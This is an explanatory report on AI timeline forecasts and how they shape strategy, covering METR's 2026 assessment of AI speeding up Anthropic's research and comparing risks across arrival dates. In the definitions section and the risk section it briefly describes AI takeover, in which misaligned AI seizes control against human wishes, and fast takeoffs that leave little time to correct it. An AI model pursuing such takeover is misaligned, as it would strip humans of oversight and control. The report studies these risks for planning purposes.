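# How AI Timelines Change Risks and Strategy

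## What are AI timelines, and why does strategy depend on them?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The most important level for planning is the point at which AI starts to change civilisation, which informed people expect anywhere from next year to the second half of the century. Anyone who wants the change to go well has to act before knowing which forecast is right. Money, trained researchers and political attention are scarce, and many ways of using them, such as building up a research field or negotiating a treaty, take years to have an effect. A government that expects the change in 2027 should therefore act differently now from one that expects it in 2045.

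### What the forecasts are forecasts of

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *Superintelligence* means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Neither term has a fixed boundary. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud and pack for it, but as the mist thickens around them, they cannot say at which step they entered it.

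Ord thinks AI has already reached the point where whether it counts as AGI is debatable. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the frontier systems of the day did count, though Ord sets a higher bar. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets the bar higher still. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One person can therefore say that AGI is here and another that it is years away, even if they agree on all the facts. The policy researcher Helen Toner mostly avoids the term for this reason in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025).

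Ord plans around a different threshold, *transformative AI*, meaning AI capable enough to bring dramatic change across civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, as the upheaval would probably disrupt whatever was still unfinished. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate now to work on AI safety is betting, among other things, that transformative AI will not arrive before 2032.

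Ord's examples could come true in different years, though. AI able to seize control might exist well before half the workforce had lost its jobs. Some plans also have earlier deadlines than others, particularly those concerning how AI might come to improve itself.

An *intelligence explosion* is very rapid AI progress caused by AI doing the work of improving AI. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* examines a version driven mainly by better software, in which capabilities improve vastly within months or years because human or AI developers learn to use computing power more efficiently. One milestone along the way is the *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR), which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

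*Takeoff speed* is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Two people whose timelines put the start of this transition at the same date can still disagree about whether governments will have weeks or years to respond. A fast takeoff could give the leading company or state a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all others. It could also leave people little time to notice and correct a misaligned system, which is how many researchers picture an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes.

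Forecasters use many different thresholds, so two dates can seem to conflict when they refer to different events. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ord contrasts this with the forecaster Ege Erdil's median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Much of that gap is real disagreement, but some of it comes from the different thresholds, since an AI could outthink nearly everyone for years before firms had rebuilt every remote job around it.

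A single forecaster's estimates show more clearly how a timeline depends on the milestone being forecast. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works at the AI Futures Project, had a median of December 2030 for AGI, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. At around the same time, his median for an "automated coder" was late 2029, about a year earlier, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

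Forecasts also differ in their political assumptions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in August 2026 that they had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, but some of them had assumed the dates did not. They now forecast what happens if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Such a date will tend to be earlier than one from a forecaster who expects regulation to slow progress, even if both hold the same view of the technology.

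### Reading a timeline

A forecaster's timeline is better expressed as a probability distribution than as a single year. The distribution spreads 100% of the forecaster's belief over all the possible dates for a milestone and the possibility that it is never reached. Most of these distributions are right-skewed, meaning they climb steeply to a peak within a few years and then fall away in a long tail. This is because AI cannot reach a future milestone earlier than today, but there is no limit on how late it can do so. As a result, several numbers that would be the same on a symmetrical curve, such as the most likely year and the median year, differ.

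Ord examines the probability distribution that Kokotajlo held in early 2026 for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The *mode*, or most likely year, was 2028. Yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would come by then, so anyone who took 2028 as his prediction would believe something he thought was probably false. The *median*, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, was 2030. His *80% interval*, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. He therefore put about 40% of the probability between the median and the end of that interval, a span of more than two decades, and another 10% on later dates.

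Ord also divides the same curve by American presidential terms. Kokotajlo is a leading figure among those who expect AI soon, yet his numbers implied a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in later ones. Ord suggests that a smart policymaker would reply that the forecaster evidently has no idea when it will happen. Ord considers that a little unfair but a much better summary than "four years", which nearly everybody would take to mean between three and five.

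This confusion affected media coverage of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research during 2027, and many outlets reported this as a precise prediction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year, the one they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's own median had already moved to 2028 by publication. Ord worried that when 2027 passed without incident, people would write off everyone concerned about AI risk, not just this group.

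Since Ord wrote, the forecast has moved earlier. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all judged that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is very nearly the one in Ord's example. The range covers several authors' views, but even its lower end is above the 27% that Kokotajlo had given for a slightly later date. The early-2026 curve is still useful for learning to read a timeline, but it no longer shows what Kokotajlo believes.

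### How "long" came to mean what "short" once did

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have shifted along with the forecasts. Before ChatGPT, Toner recalls, people with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might come within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should begin immediately because it could take decades. Even this was a bold position, and Toner points to a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. People with "long timelines" replied that there was no sign of such AI arriving in the next 30 years or so, and that people should focus on the problems of existing systems, such as bias and surveillance.

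By 2025 the range had narrowed sharply. Toner finds that projections from both industry leaders and traditional sceptics now mostly fall between three and twenty years. A sceptic who says "twenty years" today is giving the same estimate that people alarmed about AI gave a decade ago, so the old argument for starting early applies on the sceptic's timeline too.

It is less certain how far the shift extends beyond people who follow AI closely. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay objected that long timelines had become short only within tech circles. The commenter described a room of computational physicists who, when asked two months earlier whether AI could soon do their jobs, had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". Surveys partly support the commenter. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers, in 2022 and again in 2023, when unaided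 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ord reports that the combined forecast timelines shortened by about 30% between the two surveys, but that their 80% intervals still ran from years to centuries. The narrowing that Toner describes is real among the people whose forecasts drive the debate, but it is not a consensus among scientists in general.

The meanings of these terms have shifted over time, so this report defines them by date. Timelines are *short* if transformative AI arrives before about 2030, *medium* if it arrives between about 2030 and 2040, and *long* if it arrives after about 2040. Under the older usage, an arrival in 2042, sixteen years away, would have counted as short. The report's worked scenarios use the years 2027, 2035 and 2045, taken from Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). In those scenarios, the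 year is when AI research and development becomes fully automated, which could happen somewhat before the wider upheaval.

### From forecasts to strategy

The study of what to do about all this is called *macrostrategy*. The term comes from the circle around the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. Bostrom described macrostrategy as the study of how long-term outcomes for humanity may depend on present-day actions. The institute did this kind of work from the start, but Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the term emerged only in the later years. By 2016 Bostrom was using it as the title of a talk.

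Its guiding idea was the "crucial consideration", which Bostrom's *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* describes as an argument or fact that would overturn one's conclusions about where to direct effort, rather than slightly adjust them. Sandberg compares it to realising that you have been holding the map upside down. The date of transformative AI is a plausible candidate. Someone who has planned a thirty-year career in AI policy would have to rethink the whole plan if they came to believe that the decisive events will be over in three years.

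AI macrostrategy is the study of which uses of money, labour and influence would do most to make the arrival of advanced AI go well. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, a forum post from early 2023, divides this work into estimating particular quantities, such as timelines, takeoff speed and the difficulty of aligning AI, and combining those estimates into a picture that can guide action. The post's guess was that fewer than twenty people worked mainly on the second part. Combining the estimates matters because the quantities interact. For example, even the most promising research programme available may be a bad investment if it needs fifteen years and advanced AI is eight years away.

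Forecasting is an input to macrostrategy, and carrying out a policy comes after both. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) defines strategy as research done to inform interventions, as distinct from executing them. Suppose a charitable fund is deciding whether to spend its whole endowment by 2028. Estimating the chance of transformative AI by that year is forecasting. Macrostrategy uses that estimate, and whatever else is known about what money can buy at each stage, to work out whether spending early is better than waiting. If the fund then pays out the money, it is executing the policy.

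Strategy depends on how likely each date is and how much a given effort could achieve if that date proved correct. Forethought calls the second quantity *leverage*, and deliberately leaves likelihood out of it. Stein-Perlman had proposed much the same approach three years earlier, giving priority to possible worlds according to their probability multiplied by how much better they would go if one worked on them. The expected value of a plan is found by multiplying the probability of each date by the good the plan would do in that case, then adding up the results.

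A research team choosing which AI timeline to prepare for needs to consider both how likely each timeline is and how much its work would help if that timeline were correct. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in the 2030s. Preparing for the earlier period could cut the risk of AI takeover by 0.3 percentage points if AI arrived then, while preparing for the later period could cut it by 0.1 points if AI arrived then. The expected reduction is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 points for the earlier period and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 points for the later one, so the team should prepare for the earlier period even though it is half as likely. If the team could reduce risk by the same amount in either period, it should prepare for the later one.

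Stein-Perlman concedes that this calculation simplifies by treating research as useful only in the scenario it was intended for, when most research is of some use in several. But distinguishing how likely a timeline is from how much it matters clears up much apparent disagreement. Ord observes that people who talk constantly about the next few years often do not think transformative AI will *probably* come that soon. They think it might, and that it would matter enormously if it did. More conservative people reply that 10 to 20 years is likelier than two or three, but that claim is only about probability. Both views are correct under Ord's own probability distribution.

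## When do forecasters now expect transformative AI?

The evidence that moved forecasts most in late 2026 was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was now the main reason. Within a week, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast for automated AI research to 2027. Other careful forecasts, made before METR published, centre on 2038 or the middle of the century.

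### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staffing and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, though METR did not try those itself. METR took no payment except free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

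The main public measurement of AI progress uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI designed the index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR also drew on unpublished evidence to reach its own judgement of "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, and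 not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement. The finding also concerns *well-specified tasks*, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade, and METR is unsure how far it applies to messier work.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

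METR says unreleased models make a lasting change in the pace of AI progress more plausible than a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model followed by a return to the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and thinks these models rule out the single jump. Using public models alone, one can still argue for it.

It is harder to say how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no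 consensus. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Without those details, readers have to take this finding, one of the most important, on trust. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about that division.

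Anthropic's own figures point the same way. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

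The speed-up could still have a more ordinary cause. In a November comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed that the industry's best scores on the Epoch index had already started climbing about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. That was when OpenAI introduced *reasoning models*, which companies train by trial and reward to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they showed one of similar size. Nostalgebraist suggests that the same training method may have reached Anthropic later. If so, Anthropic's rate of improvement rose once, and nothing about that would make it rise again. This is a good objection, and the public evidence does not answer it. METR agrees that AI was not the only cause of the speed-up in late 2025. METR's claim is about what sustains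 the pace now, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for that claim.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress is a bigger change than it may sound. Researchers are only one of several inputs to progress, so AI has to far more than double their speed to double the overall pace. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

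Cotra's calculation begins with *effective compute*, a measure of overall capability. It is the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements in algorithms that let a developer get more out of the same hardware. Growth rates add when quantities are multiplied, so if training compute grows at a rate *c* and the multipliers at a rate *m*, effective compute grows at *c* + *m*. To double that rate while *c* stays the same, the multipliers must grow at *c* + 2*m*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times their old rate. If training compute had been growing half as fast as the multipliers, algorithmic progress would have to become 2.5 times as fast, and if the two had been growing equally fast, 3 times. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

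The next step is to work out how much labour must speed up to produce a given speedup in algorithmic progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster researchers alone do not speed up discovery in proportion. Cotra uses a *Cobb-Douglas* function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. With compute held fixed, labour has to speed up by the square of the desired speedup in progress, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires labour to be 4 to 9 times faster.

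The last adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and each later one takes more work. Before AI contributed much, hiring and growth in compute offset this enough to keep the rate of progress steady. Sustaining a doubled rate requires labour to grow faster than hiring allows, so AI has to help more each month. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, AI must be speeding up labour about 10 times, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

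She means that each researcher gets as much done as if they lived through ten days for every day outside. This is a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people don't get ten times as much done in an hour. The AI safety group Redwood Research calls this *serial labour acceleration*. Ryan Greenblatt's post for the group, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, explains that a figure of 4 would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having technical staff who worked four times as fast without AI. At the time, Greenblatt thought even 4 was very unlikely.

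Direct evidence for a tenfold speed-up is thin, so Cotra's figure of 10 comes almost entirely from working backwards from METR's figure of 2. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, but Brinsa traces that number to informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred a speed-up of more than 2 from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. That inference assumes the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it. In a survey of AI users in May, METR (2026) found that people thought AI had made them about three times faster but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

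Much therefore depends on that speed-up of 2. The table repeats the first two steps of the calculation for other speed-ups. It assumes that training compute had been growing at 50% to 100% of the multipliers' rate, and it leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Algorithmic progress must speed up by | Labour must speed up by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
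| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

At 1.4, the figure for all developers, a labour speed-up of about 3 would be enough, which is much less startling.

The result also depends on the assumption that compute for experiments stayed on its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this, because a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's version of the formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling algorithmic progress takes about 3.5 times the labour. If experiment compute also doubles, it takes only twice the labour. Counting the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below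 50%, compared with METR's guess of 80%. METR excludes *training* compute, but that doesn't answer the objection, which is about compute for experiments. AI arguably deserves some credit for compute that the company bought only because AI had made its researchers faster. The distinction between AI's contribution and that of compute still matters for forecasting, because a company can run out of money or chips for experiments even if its AI keeps improving.

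### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, as better AI speeds up further improvements to AI, and that a naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project has modelled that loop in more detail than anyone else, and its forecasts changed substantially during 2026.

In January Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still December 2030. His group's model then relied on METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The group came to think this method had serious weaknesses, because nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate. In August it added two other methods, described in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One uses AI companies'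 revenue, and the other, which the group prefers, uses *coding uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method measures how long the gain above 1 takes to double (going from 1.5 to 2 is one doubling) and extends that trend to the level of an automated coder. The group's timelines became slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, now gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

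METR's report came less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster than the historical rate, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The report was the biggest reason for their November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and a 35% to 65% chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028.

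They reached this forecast by using several simple extrapolations alongside their full model. In the first row below, *research taste* means skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extending the recent pace in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
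| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Software speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Full AI Futures Model, fitted to METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Most of the simple methods leave out the feedback loop. For instance, the straight-line extrapolation of research taste assumes that progress keeps its recent pace, and it still gives 2027. This is probably the strongest part of the group's case because it does not depend on Cotra's compounding, though it still requires that the recent pace last and that research taste be the right thing to measure.

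The full model includes the loop, which is partly why its date is earlier. To fit it to METR's report, the group ran the model with its existing range of settings, kept only the runs in which the AI-driven speed-up matched METR's estimate for November, and checked when those runs reached the milestone. In the typical run that was kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later.

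A median of February 2027, under three months away, deserves some suspicion. The surviving runs were very unlikely under the model, and a model that has just missed so badly is an unreliable guide to what comes next. The group looked for the cause of the miss but could not reach strong conclusions. The group's own forecast, "at some point in 2027", is rightly less precise than the filtered median. The six rows are also not independent evidence, because nearly all of them draw on what one company measured or reported about itself. If Anthropic's late-2025 speed-up was a one-off, several of them would be wrong together.

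### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. He gave this estimate in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded on 2 July, four months before METR's report. Ord treats the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline for solving alignment. He could not rule out its arrival within nine months, but he thought a later date more likely.

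One of Ord's reasons is the importance of experience. He says forecasters commonly confuse intelligence with capability. A brilliant newcomer is often worse at a job than a less intelligent colleague with ten years' experience, and the same could be true of AI in work where the lessons come slowly and nobody has written them down. Another reason is *diffusion*, the slow spread of a technology through firms and institutions that have to reorganise before they can use it. He also argues that research takes more than *hill-climbing*, which means making repeated small improvements to something one can already measure. AI could become superb at raising scores and still be poor at deciding which questions to ask. Partly for that reason, he thinks AI self-improvement might not work at all.

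Diffusion matters a great deal for forecasts of unemployment or economic growth, but much less for forecasts of automated research inside an AI company, which can put a new model to work months before the public sees it. METR's report barely weakens the argument about hill-climbing. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where hill-climbing works best, and found that AI still could not make major contributions on its own to the core of model training. If Ord is right about research, the curves that Lifland and colleagues extend could keep rising for years without AI becoming a superhuman researcher.

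Ord also argues in his Forethought essay that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, wherever they are centred, because too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to justify a narrow range. Someone who is sure of 2027 must assume that equally capable people in other fields, with other evidence, have almost no chance of judging the question better.

The most systematic survey of such people gives even later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. The institute asked panelists how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree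 before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen if it did.

Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that this definition had been met. Assuming it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

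The 2050 date applies only to futures in which agreement comes before 2100. Combining it with the 80% chance of such agreement gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The panel still expects AI to matter enormously long before then. When asked to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, experts gave a 24% chance to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level of the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of an impact most people would call transformative, compared with roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 under the institute's definition. Much of the difference between LEAP and Ord may come from the strictness of that definition and the requirement that most of a panel agree.

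### Who has been too slow, and who too fast

Past accuracy can help somewhat in choosing among these forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions by several groups, and his own, with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, expecting much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, an estimate of six to 18 months would have done well.

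Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. According to Benjamin Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a problem of that order by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

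AI was progressing faster than the LEAP panel forecast while its survey was open. Experts and superforecasters both predicted that the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability would reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of three hours and six minutes for Mythos.

*AI 2027* turned out to be one of the most accurate forecasts, though many readers had considered it an extreme case. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its own scenario.

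All this is evidence for moving LEAP's dates earlier, but Todd scores only one 18-month period, and much of the error has a single cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters, including Todd, did not know whether the faster trend would last. Misses that share a cause are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. The forecasts he could score were also weighted towards benchmarks and revenue, because those come due within 18 months. Most people who forecast large effects on employment and economic output expected little by now, and they were right. So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests but judged its wider effects rather well, which supports Ord's point about diffusion more than it supports either camp's dates.

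Forecasters who work most closely on AI have predicted both faster and slower progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later after publishing *AI 2027*, then moved them much earlier. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

### What a planner can use

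| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers replace the best human ones, with no deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ord | July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and at least double scientific progress | Median 2038 |
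| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

These dates are for different events, so they should not be averaged, and all of them could be nearly right. An AI company could automate its research in late 2027, the results could take until the 2030s to transform science, and a panel of experts could take another decade to agree that AI beats a strong professional in every office job. A planner should first ask which event would make the plan no longer useful. For work on how companies supervise automated research, that event is in the first row of the table, and the LEAP date is nearly irrelevant. The reverse is true for a programme to retrain office workers.

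Better definitions would not remove all of the disagreement, though. Someone who gives even a 35% chance to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 would find it hard to share Ord's median of 2038. They differ over whether fast progress on tasks with clear answers will lead to skill at tasks without them, and over whether the speed-up will cause further acceleration. METR may have seen evidence on both questions that the public has not.

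Even so, some plans no longer look defensible under any of these forecasts. One is to treat arrival in the next two or three years as too unlikely to prepare for. Even Ord, whose median is more than a decade away, could not rule out arrival within nine months. Another is to prepare only for arrival in 2027. Even the highest probability that Lifland and colleagues give leaves a 35% chance that AI will not outperform top experts by the start of 2028, and that does not account for governments or companies slowing development.

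Planners should also expect the forecasts to keep changing. In January, someone relying on Kokotajlo's median could have thought a four-year project would finish in time, but by November they would have had reason to doubt it. Waiting for the forecasts to stabilize may not help, because the tests behind them are becoming less informative. METR notes that the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated, with models scoring too near the top for further gains to show. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's tests of public models, the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

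## How do the risks change with the date of arrival?

A later arrival would probably make AI takeover less likely, because more people would have worked on preventing it and AI would probably improve more gradually once it could do its own research. Other risks grow with the wait, because each extra year is another in which a war or an engineered pandemic could happen, or China could overtake the United States in AI. The most detailed comparison comes from Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, in the Forethought note behind the scenarios for 2027, 2035 and 2045. They call it a rough research note, and most of its numbers are guesses.

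### The world in 2027, 2035 and 2045

The table summarises what Taylor and MacAskill expect the world to look like when AI research becomes fully automated in each scenario.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Probably the US, perhaps through a newer company or a government project, with a substantial chance of China | The US and China about equally likely |
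| How far AI has spread | Little use by governments or by industries other than software | About a decade of wide use at today's level or above | Long since part of the economy and daily life |
| What governments have done | No major US funding for AI safety research and no binding international agreement | Had time to get used to AI and to adopt it | Had two decades to notice the risks and spend money on them |
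| Takeoff | Fast, driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still, perhaps with a long period of human-level AI labour |

If human-level AI arrived in 2027, the world would be much like today's, and people would have little time to use the AI for safety research before superintelligence followed. By 2035, investment in AI may have collapsed and recovered. By 2045, today's safety researchers would have had almost twenty more years to learn and raise money, but their money and contacts might be much less useful if the leading projects were in China.

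Toby Ord's essay for Forethought adds detail to the 2035 world. The US would be two presidential terms beyond the current one. Unemployment might be above 10%, and public feeling about AI might be strong enough to allow regulation that no politician would propose today. China might have invaded Taiwan, which would cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. More broadly, Ord argues that the world changes through chance as well as trends. The past nine years brought a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, and the next nine could bring shocks as large. The 2045 column of the table is therefore much less reliable than the 2027 column.

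### Why an early arrival would probably be a fast one

AI could speed up its own improvement by writing better software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. These feedback loops run at different speeds. A company can try out a new training method within weeks and use it in its next model. A better chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chips, and expanding production means building more factories, which takes years. Taylor and MacAskill expect AI to automate the faster loops first. If AI could do all AI research by 2027, software would drive most of the progress that followed, while people were still designing and building the hardware. In the 2045 scenario, chip production is more likely to be the main driver, and AI could then improve only as fast as new factories were built.

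The difficulty of improving AI also links when it reaches human level at research to how quickly it goes from there to superintelligence. Both steps would take longer if each small gain in intelligence turned out to need much more work than it does now, and less time if gains came easily.

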